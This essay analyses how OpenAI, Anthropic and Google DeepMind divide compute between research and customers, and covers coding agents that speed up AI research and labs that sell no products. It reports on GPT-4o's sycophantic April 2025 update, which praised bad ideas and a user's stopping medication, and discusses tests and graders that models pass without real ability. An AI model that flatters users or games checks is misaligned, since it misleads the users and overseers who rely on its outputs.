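More chips bring more research only if serving customers doesn't use all of them. Laboratories rarely publish how they divide their computing, but outsiders can roughly estimate the split at OpenAI and Anthropic from leaked accounts, electrical power figures and the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026. Research compute grew severalfold at both companies, but its share of the total fell at OpenAI and rose at Anthropic.

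### A smaller share of a much larger total

Epoch AI based its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending on press reports about documents shown to investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research computing, the last being one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would put OpenAI's actual 2024 spending on research computing at $2 billion. On that assumption, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development and about $2 billion on serving customers, so research took about 71% of the total. If the cost was spread over three years, research's share would be about 75%.

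The documents included a projection for the last quarter, so their figures may be somewhat wrong. But OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion that year, and a serving cost of $1.8 billion would leave it with about half its revenue, which is plausible for a software business.

In 2025 OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing, including about $8 billion for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Spending on computing for research rose by about 60%, while spending on computing for customers more than quadrupled.

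Researchers look better off when computing is measured in chips. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.6 gigawatts of power at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI converted this into chips, using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling and the power each draws. Computing grew faster than power because one of Nvidia's newer chips does the work of about 2.5 H100s while drawing less than 1.5 times the electricity of one H100. The table applies the spending shares to the totals in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

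| OpenAI, in H100 equivalents | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 386,000 | 1,700,000 |
| Research share | 71% | 50% |
| Research compute | 275,000 | 850,000 |
| Serving compute | 110,000 | 850,000 |

OpenAI's research compute roughly tripled even as research's share of the total fell. Researchers would have had fewer chips than the year before only if their share had dropped below about 16%. If it had stayed at 71%, they would have had about 1.2 million chips, some 360,000 more than they did. One could attribute that difference to serving customers, but this assumes OpenAI could have rented 1.7 million chips without those customers, which is doubtful.

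These figures are approximate because the calculation multiplies the chips at the end of a year by a share of the whole year's spending, and assumes that a chip costs the same whatever it is used for. The totals are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for 2025 is 1.25 million to 2.19 million. When it estimated the totals from cloud bills instead of power, it got 506,000 and 1.64 million. With those totals, research compute only a little more than doubled, from about 360,000 to 820,000.

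The totals also probably leave out the chips that Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might increase the totals by up to a quarter. Counting all of those chips as computing for customers would lower research's share in 2025 to 40%, but OpenAI's researchers would still have had the same number of chips.

### Most research compute goes on experiments

OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, which used only about a tenth of its research and development compute. Most of that money went on GPT-4.5. Its training run cost about $390 million, based on the middle values of Epoch AI's ranges, with about 63,000 chips running for 122 days at $2.12 an hour each.

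Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, which had to publish their accounts before selling shares in January 2026. Final training runs took 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

A laboratory at the frontier has many plausible ideas and doesn't know which ones will still work in a large model. Suppose it tries 200 ideas at $0.5 million each, repeats the best 40 at $5 million each, and then tests 8 of those at $50 million each. It has spent $700 million before it starts a final run costing $100 million. (These numbers are invented, but they put the final run at an eighth of the total, close to Z.ai's share.)

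A company that copies the leaders should be able to skip many experiments. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final training runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The percentages also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle between experiments and after failed jobs, so final runs account for a larger share of useful computing than of spending.

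A product deadline that cuts a final run short therefore affects only a small part of a laboratory's research. Decisions about whose experiments get chips matter far more, and customers can influence those decisions. MiniMax got about a third of its 2025 revenue from its Hailuo video models, and Denain and Wu estimate that one version of Hailuo accounted for about 40% of the company's spending on final training runs.

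### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, is the best source so far on how a frontier laboratory spends its money. The first three rows below are Anthropic's own figures. Tom's Hardware estimated the other two.

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
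| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

The last row is the compute bill minus serving and free access. It is a minimum because the cost of serving customers may include things other than compute. On these figures, spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold and rose from at least 51% of the compute bill to at least 66%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated from press reports that $4.1 billion went to research and $2.7 billion to serving in all of 2025. That puts research at 60%, between the two minimum shares.

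"Internal use" means Anthropic staff using Claude. Some of those staff build or sell products, so not all of the $5.93 billion went toward making models more capable or more general.

Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold while the cost of serving customers rose 2.3-fold. Its revenue per dollar spent on serving rose from $1.14 to $6.84. Cheaper and more efficient serving explains part of this increase, but Anthropic was also short of chips. It told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute", so with more chips it would have served more customers and spent more on serving them.

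Anthropic's use of its compute during this shortage suggests that customers do not always push research aside. The company runs its compute as a single pool and could have moved more of it to paying customers, who were bringing in nearly seven times what it cost to serve them. It still kept about two thirds of the pool for training, research and its own staff. Managers who cared only about this year's sales probably would not have done that, but they may have been thinking about next year's sales, since customers leave a laboratory whose models fall behind.

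### Who paid for the research

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's customers paid $0.14 billion more than it cost to serve them, and the company spent at least $1.2 billion on training, research and internal use. Investors covered nearly all the difference. In the first half of 2026, customers paid $13.9 billion more than it cost to serve them. Marketing and fees to companies that resell Claude reduced that to about $10.8 billion. This was enough to cover the research compute but not salaries and other expenses as well, so Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year.

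Outside capital remained important to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports that Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion. Lenders also financed companies that buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, including one deal worth $35 billion and another worth $63 billion. Because Anthropic orders much of its capacity more than a year ahead, it must have committed to many of the chips it used in 2026 when its sales were still small. Investors' confidence allowed it to secure this capacity, which customers were paying for by 2026.

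OpenAI was further from breaking even in 2025. Its revenue was $13.07 billion, about 38% of its $34 billion in costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which takes the revenue and cost figures from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified.

More customers don't always leave more money for research. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter to $17 billion, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations accounts for some of that decline, though Anthropic mainly blamed the price of computing.

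Anthropic's compute bill reached $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48%, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). About half of that went to short-term rentals, which cost significantly more than capacity under long contracts. Anthropic expects to rely on these rentals even more in the near term and plans to replace them later with cheaper data centres of its own, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Renting extra chips at a premium lets the company serve customers without taking chips from its researchers, but it leaves less money from each new sale for the next model.

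Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A laboratory that can keep adding chips this quickly has less need to choose between serving customers and doing research.

### Google rents chips to a rival

Google runs a frontier laboratory and also rents chips to other companies, so its researchers compete for computing with cloud customers as well as with users of Google's own products. Alphabet's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025 and forecast just over half for 2026. Some of the cloud share runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses that buy access to them.

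Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's research and models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

Google had about 3.4 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025. On the middle estimate, DeepMind would have had nearly 1.6 million of them, including the chips that run Gemini for customers, but its share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. On that estimate, DeepMind had slightly fewer than OpenAI, even though Google probably owns more AI chips than any other company. The rest of Google Cloud's half, about 1.1 million, went to outside customers or to running other developers' models.

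Anthropic, one of Google's cloud customers, has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033. DeepMind can't use the chips that Google rents to Anthropic, but if Anthropic divides them as it divides the rest of its compute, it uses about two-thirds of them for its own training, research and internal work. Renting chips to Anthropic therefore moves research from one laboratory to another, whereas a chip rented to a bank for processing invoices may no longer be used for research at all.

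None of this shows that DeepMind had to cancel anything. The most direct evidence of cancelled or refused research comes from OpenAI.

### Refused requests at OpenAI

In March 2025, OpenAI released an image generator so popular that the company ran out of compute to run it. Greg Brockman later said in a company video that OpenAI had taken "a bunch of compute from research" to meet the demand. He called this "sacrificing the future for the present", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. He had a motive for saying so, since OpenAI was explaining why it needed so many data centres, but the admission was unflattering.

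He did not say how much compute moved or for how long. If researchers had lost, for example, a third of their chips for a month, they would have lost about 3% of the year's research compute. A few episodes like that would not slow a laboratory much, but a lasting change in which projects got chips could do more harm.

In December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI that put ChatGPT ahead of other projects. Google had just released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on independent tests, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code.

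In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing ten current and former employees, reported that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The Irish Times also ran the article, as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Researchers at OpenAI have to ask top executives for computing credits. Several people said executives had often refused researchers who did not work on language models, or had given them too little to test their ideas. The teams behind the image generator DALL-E and the video model Sora, which OpenAI closed in March 2026, felt neglected. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the past year.

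The most senior person to leave was Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning. He left in January 2026 after seven years, saying he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to ...". Tworek was interested in continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders had rejected his requests for more staff and compute, which led to a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

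The article linked two other departures to the same change in strategy, but they are weaker evidence about compute. Andrea Vallone had worked on how ChatGPT should respond to users who become attached to it, and Tom Cunningham was an economist who suggested that OpenAI's economic research was turning into promotion.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research was still central to OpenAI and still received most of its compute and investment. He said the work included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves, on questions beyond any one product. In his view, releasing products improved the science by bringing faster feedback and more rigour. He added that OpenAI had never been more confident in its long-term plan to work toward an automated researcher.

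Chen's claim about compute fits Epoch AI's estimate only under a generous definition of long-term research. If research and development of every kind took half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, nearly all of that work, including training the next GPT model, would have to count as long-term for long-term research to take most of the company's compute. Research and development's share may also have risen by the time he spoke. Chen did not deny that particular people had been turned down, and we can't infer from the existence of hundreds of projects how many chips each one got.

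The employees' account also has weaknesses, since ten people are a small part of a large company and those who lose an argument over resources are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the reasons Brockman gave Kantrowitz a few months later for dropping Sora support their main point, that OpenAI lacked the compute for a second line of models. Brockman also said that deciding how to divide its compute was becoming more painful.

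It is harder to tell whether Tworek lost because of customers. People familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model design was more promising. A chief scientist with no customers might have made the same decision. OpenAI had hardly anything to sell when it put a large share of its computers into one bet on GPT-3. But a former employee described a "cut-throat race" to have the best model every quarter, in which companies had to stick to what they knew. Continual learning is unlikely to produce a better chatbot within a quarter, even if it might eventually be useful for general AI.

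### More research, fewer directions

Chen and his critics could both be right, because OpenAI's research compute could triple while research outside the main method shrank. Suppose that in 2024 a fifth of the research compute went to work unrelated to language models, and that by the end of 2025 this had fallen to a twentieth. (OpenAI has not published either figure.)

| H100 equivalents | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
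|---|---|---|
| Language models | 220,000 | 807,500 |
| Everything else | 55,000 | 42,500 |
| All research | 275,000 | 850,000 |

Language model researchers would have nearly four times as many chips, and other researchers would have about a quarter fewer. Total research computing is growing so fast that other work would still gain chips if its share fell by less than about two thirds.

Researchers could still feel shorter of compute, because small experiments become less convincing as the main models grow. An idea that works at one size often fails at another. If a persuasive test needs three times as many chips as it did a year ago, 42,500 chips support only about a quarter as many tests as 55,000 did then. This may be what OpenAI's staff meant when they complained of getting too little compute to check an idea.

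But pursuing many ideas at once should take only a small share of OpenAI's computing. Fifty projects with 500 H100 equivalents each would use 25,000, or 3% of its research compute at the end of 2025. At $2 an hour per H100 equivalent, each project would use almost $9 million worth of computing in a year, more than the final training run of GPT-3 cost. A shortage of chips therefore can't fully explain as many refusals as the employees described. Tworek also asked for staff, and a company trying to beat Google every quarter may be less willing to spare good researchers than chips.

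## Coding agents: products that also do the laboratories' own research, 2025 to 2026

Much of the compute that OpenAI took from its side projects in 2026 went to its coding agent, Codex. A coding agent takes a request in ordinary language, such as finding out why a shop's checkout page is slow. It reads the program's files, changes some of them, runs the program, looks at the errors and tries again, sometimes for hours.

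Customers pay well for coding agents, and the laboratories' own researchers use the same agents all day. Second Thoughts' May 2026 essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* suggests that coding agents may be the most important technology of the moment, because they earn so much money and also speed up AI research. Most earlier AI products could earn money but could not speed up research.

### Training on work that a computer can check

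Coding suits AI training because a computer can check much of the work. SWE-bench, a standard test, gives a model a real program and a real bug report, and counts the model's fix if the program then passes its tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly full marks in two years.

The same kind of check can train a model. The model makes several attempts at a task, a computer tests each one, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. In a simple version, each attempt earns a reward r of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the size and direction of the adjustment depend on how it did compared with the group's average, r̄:

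A = r − r̄

If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each success gets a push of +0.75 and each failure gets a push of −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

The average squared push is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing. It is largest when the model passes half the time, and about 25 times smaller when it passes 99% of the time. Training tasks therefore become less useful as the model improves, and the laboratory has to keep finding harder ones. The result is similar to the graded sequence of problems that Minsky asked for in 1961.

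Making such tasks is slow. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites an account from Mechanize, a company that builds them, of one engineer spending a week on a task that fixes a single failure observed in a frontier model. The checks also miss problems. Reed mentions a finding that maintainers of the programs in SWE-bench would reject almost half of the fixes that the automatic grader accepts.

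### What customers add

A laboratory could do all this training without selling anything, but customers provide money and difficult work that nobody at the laboratory would have thought of. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The company analysed about 400,000 of their sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 to see how they used it.

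Some companies train directly on what customers do. Google trains on conversations with its Gemini chatbot if the user has left the history setting on, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, and does something similar with its coding tool, Antigravity, unless the user turns off data collection. But a company can also learn a good deal from customers without training on their code. If customers keep interrupting the agent at the same point, engineers know which failure the next training task should target.

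### The laboratory as its own customer

The third part of the loop is the laboratories' own use of their agents. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken a person two or three days.

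Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Faster training code lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips, and some of those experiments lead to a better model, which the company can sell and use.

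Only part of this loop needs customers. A well-funded laboratory with no product could train an agent on checkable tasks and give it to its own staff, or it could buy one. *Second Thoughts* repeats a report that engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Claude to Google's own tools, and that several threatened to leave if they had to switch. When Anthropic sells a coding agent, it speeds up research at other organisations too, including its rivals.

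### Claude Code and OpenAI's lag

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. By January 2026, a writer for the technology newsletter Every was doing most of their programming in it, though they still thought Codex excelled at complex, detailed projects (*OpenAI Has Some Catching Up to Do*, 2026). Claude Code contributed heavily to the growth that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past OpenAI's in spring 2026.

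Sam Altman discussed the reversal with Alex Heath for a TIME cover story, *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*, in August 2026. According to a Chinese account, 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), Altman admitted that OpenAI had made mistakes and fallen behind where it wanted to be in products and pretraining research.

In this account, the main cause on the product side was ChatGPT's success. The chatbot grew so fast that OpenAI overlooked programmers and businesses, and it encouraged the company to make other entertaining products, such as Sora, which took resources away from harder work. Yet Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI, in Duel With Anthropic, Doubles Down on AI That Writes Software* that ChatGPT had become a multibillion-dollar business largely because programmers used it.

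OpenAI's models did well on tests, and Greg Brockman maintained that they had always led on coding benchmarks. But OpenAI, despite its excellent researchers, had paid too little attention to whether an agent could pick up an interrupted task or work across many files. Its rival's customers were asking for these abilities every day, and an AI system that is supposed to do most human work will need them too.

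The pretraining lag is harder to attribute to ChatGPT. Altman mentioned the two shortfalls together, but the account contains no claim that one caused the other. The need to keep ChatGPT cheap to run may have contributed, but OpenAI's researchers might have neglected pretraining anyway because they were gaining so much from reasoning.

In December 2025 OpenAI said that more than 92% of its technical staff used its own coding agent, Codex, and that engineers who did so completed about 70% more code changes. Second Thoughts judged that by May 2026 OpenAI's newest model was level with Anthropic's and Codex had nearly caught up with Claude Code. In July OpenAI earned more from businesses than from consumers for the first time. ChatGPT's success may have delayed OpenAI's work on coding agents by a year or so, but it delayed the field much less, because Anthropic was building them in the meantime.

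### How much of the research is automated

All three laboratories have published figures on how much of their work AI now does. They measure different things.

| Laboratory | Measure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New code written by Claude | over 80% (May) |
| Anthropic | AI research and development led by Claude | 26% (August) |
| OpenAI | Agents' working days per human working day, in research | 3.1 (mid-August) |
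| Google DeepMind | Production code written by AI | over 75% |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that still need a person's edits | about 88% (September) |

Before Claude Code, Claude wrote a few percent of Anthropic's code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this overstates the real gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. Some of the extra code does jobs that people would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one kind of error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

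The 26% comes from an index that sorts research and development work into six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share Claude led was below 1% in February, and that by August Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. It was not fully autonomous in any area. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard way to measure this, and that using AI to judge AI's work has its own risks.

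OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of the company's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, at the prices customers pay. Over 250 working days that would be $150,000, about the cost of another employee. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day.

Researchers' spending on Codex had been doubling every month. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, interviewed in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026), took this as some evidence that the researchers found it valuable, but pointed out that they may previously have done similar work in ChatGPT, which the figure would leave out. He didn't think the laboratories had published any strong evidence of imminent runaway progress.

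People still choose the direction of the research. At OpenAI, high-level planning was very little of what the agents produced, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though they had far more chips to run them on.

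In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, though its researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and because people are bad at estimating such effects.

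The two numbers could still both be roughly right. Suppose that AI makes a fraction f of research work a times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The whole then speeds up by:

1/(1 − f + f/a)

METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to AI, and that share alone would raise the pace from 1 to about 1.8. If AI makes the work it takes on 12 times faster (a = 12), that work must be just under half of the total (f). In this simple formula, making the same half instantaneous would raise the pace only to about 1.9. To go much faster, AI would have to take over more of the other half, which includes waiting for experiments and deciding which ones to run. The formula can overstate the gain because it treats progress as proportional to work done, while a laboratory can also run short of chips.

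Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the index behind METR's own estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement. The pace from 2023 to 2025 might also have been unusually slow. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the acceleration is visible only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. From the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and no change in the trend.

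### Google DeepMind sees no clear speed-up

In October 2026 Google DeepMind published a safety report on its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, and said it had found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. The Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) describes the evidence. The company interviewed 12 senior leaders and specialists, who said that people were still essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong. The share of code changes that staff left entirely to an agent rose only from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

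DeepMind also tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. Before April 1, 2026, the index rose by 0.091 points a month, and afterwards by 0.118. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. A 30% speed-up would be at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, so the two laboratories' results are less contradictory than they seem, although they are based on different indexes.

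Google's leaders were more enthusiastic in public. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in the same week that Gemini models were already helping to make the next Gemini. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that this kind of self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He gave no details of how it worked. According to Xataka, he also credited Google's own chips and investments made six or seven months earlier.

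Something may have changed between the two statements, since Google released other Gemini 4 models in the meantime. But the October statement came with measurements, and the November one came from an executive whose parent company was spending about $205 billion that year and had investors to reassure. Google may also have gained less because its coding agents were worse. Second Thoughts cites an informal survey from the spring in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Gemini for coding.

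### When customers reward flattery

Customers of coding products mostly want their programs to work. Quite different things can please users of a general chatbot, as OpenAI found out in April 2025.

On April 25 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and congratulating someone on stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

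OpenAI afterwards explained that it had added a new reward to the training, based on whether users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Let a model's total reward for an answer be:

q + wa

Suppose the reward for an answer is q + wa, where q is a quality score, a is the share of users who approve, and w is the weight on approval. Someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 for quality and 60% of users like it, while a flattering one scores 6 and 85% like it. If w is 4, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 10.4 to 9.4. If w is 10, the flattering answer does, 14.5 to 14. Users still prefer good answers to bad ones in most conversations, but with the higher weight, training pushes the model toward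 flattery whenever quality and approval conflict.

OpenAI's usual safeguards failed because they measured the same thing. Results on its standard tests looked fine, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

Users' approval of a coding agent tends to follow its ability more closely than approval of a chatbot does, because flattery doesn't help a programmer whose code still crashes. An agent can still write poor code that passes the tests, and a customer in a hurry may approve it. But a program has to keep working for weeks, which is a harder test than a rating given seconds after a chatbot's answer. Products that people judge quickly and by feel give a laboratory a reason to improve things that are of little use for general AI.

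### The Goodhart objection

Reed's essay takes its title from Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that this would quickly lead to a system better than people at everything.

Reed begins with the idea that models get good at the tasks they are trained on. For most kinds of work, such as negotiating or running a company, the internet contains plenty of advice but hardly any complete records of someone doing it. Code is the exception, because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. Reed compares training models for other kinds of work to teaching AlphaZero chess from commentary instead of games.

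Reed argues that even if automated researchers invented methods that need less data, this wouldn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist at all. He thinks simulations won't help much either, because an AI system in a data centre can't tell whether its simulated negotiation resembles a real one, and what customers in a market want may not be settled until they choose. A laboratory that improved its models against its own tests would raise their scores without producing the general ability the tests were meant to measure.

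One of Anthropic's experiments looks like a small case of this. In April 2026 the company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap, using 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of compute. But people had written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, citing Bloomberg, reports that some Google staff similarly doubted whether Argon's high test scores matched its uneven performance at real programming.

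Models have also improved, though, on work that is hard to score, which suggests that practice on checkable tasks teaches them more than how to do those tasks. On the most open-ended problems that Anthropic's staff gave Claude Code, where even the engineer wasn't sure what a solution would look like, its success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged the results, and the mix of problems may have changed, but those two factors probably don't account for a 50-point rise.

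Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and had models suggest a next step. Its best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, this doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement is encouraging but not conclusive, since it is only about twice what chance would typically produce in samples of that size.

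Outside the laboratories' own research, general models have begun to control robots, which few people would have predicted from their practice at writing code. Elliot Stewart reports in Epoch AI's newsletter of October 8, 2026, that models have become much better at spotting mistakes in furniture assembly. Stewart also reports that they can't yet automate AI research, according to a new test of that ability.

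So the strong form of Reed's claim, that skills stay where a model practised them, looks wrong. A weaker form is more plausible, in which abilities spread from coding to other work, but more slowly and less reliably where nobody can check the result. Even Anthropic accepts that some knowledge takes time to gain, however clever the researcher is. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Anthropic's example of learning what a drug does over decades of use.

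The objection is also an argument for products, though people often read it as a reason to expect less from AI companies. If the missing practice exists only in real workplaces, a laboratory needs customers there, and one that kept its agents to itself would run out of things to learn. Coding agents have started to bring in those customers. In July 2026 The Next Web reported that people who weren't software developers were taking up Codex three times as fast as engineers.

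## Firms without products and firms with only features, 2023 to 2026

If products delay general AI, a laboratory that chooses not to sell anything should make more progress with the same money. Several well-known researchers have founded such laboratories since 2023. Over the same years, Apple, Microsoft and Meta put much of their AI into products they already sold. Neither group had the best model by late 2026. In November, Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of ability and trailed it by three points on another.

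### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024) and planned to release nothing until they had superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field.

The company raised $1 billion in September 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. The chipmaker Nvidia added a reported $5 billion in July 2026, according to Verdict, bringing the total to about $8 billion. OpenAI's operating loss, including pay in shares, was $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone (Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*).

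After 28 months, Safe Superintelligence had about 50 employees and had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*. Almost the only outside evidence about its research comes from Nvidia, which announced that it had invested after "rare access" to the work and that its newest chips would increase the laboratory's compute about tenfold (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia probably knows more about the research than any other outsider, but its account may be biased because it wants to sell chips.

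Sutskever has told associates that he found a "different mountain to climb" from OpenAI's, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. In August 2026 one of his investors said a first model was about to launch, but no launch followed. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* repeated speculation that the model would keep learning from whatever it read.

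The company has no customers, but Globes reported that some of its investors were thought to be pushing for progress toward a product. Sutskever has since said that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve gradual release. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025 and failed, but it hired Gross, who was the company's chief executive at the time.

Safe Superintelligence also weakens the idea that commerce makes laboratories secretive, since it has nothing to sell and publishes nothing. Meta, which sells a great deal, was still giving away research models in October 2026.

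### Laboratories built around another method

Yann LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving after 12 years as its chief AI scientist (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). His Paris company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures. They valued it at $3.5 billion before the investment, according to IBM.

AMI builds world models with a method called the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, z, that describes the scene. A second network, F, predicts the next description from the current one and the robot's action, a. Training reduces the squared error:

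‖F(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

Because the system predicts a description rather than an image, it can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as how leaves move in the wind. The error would be zero if every image had the same description, so training includes another term that keeps the descriptions varied.

In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) stacked several of these models, with each level predicting twice as far ahead per step as the one below. The top level plans a rough route, its first predicted state becomes the target for the level below, and the lowest level selects the movements. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three. A planner that used several timescales but only one kind of description succeeded a little over half as often as the three-level version. The three-level version did poorly at pushing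 a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data.

This is progress on planning, though solving a maze is far from general intelligence. FutureSearch (2026) points out that the comparison included only related methods, and that general models are also getting better at controlling robots. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test. AMI had no product in mid-November and did not expect one for about five years.

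World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, is a useful comparison because it also builds world models and raised a similar sum. It already has a product, Marble, which generates explorable 3D scenes for uses like games and visual effects, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. Marble shows that companies can sell world models early, but not which company is closer to general AI, since a scene that is useful to a game designer may not help a robot plan.

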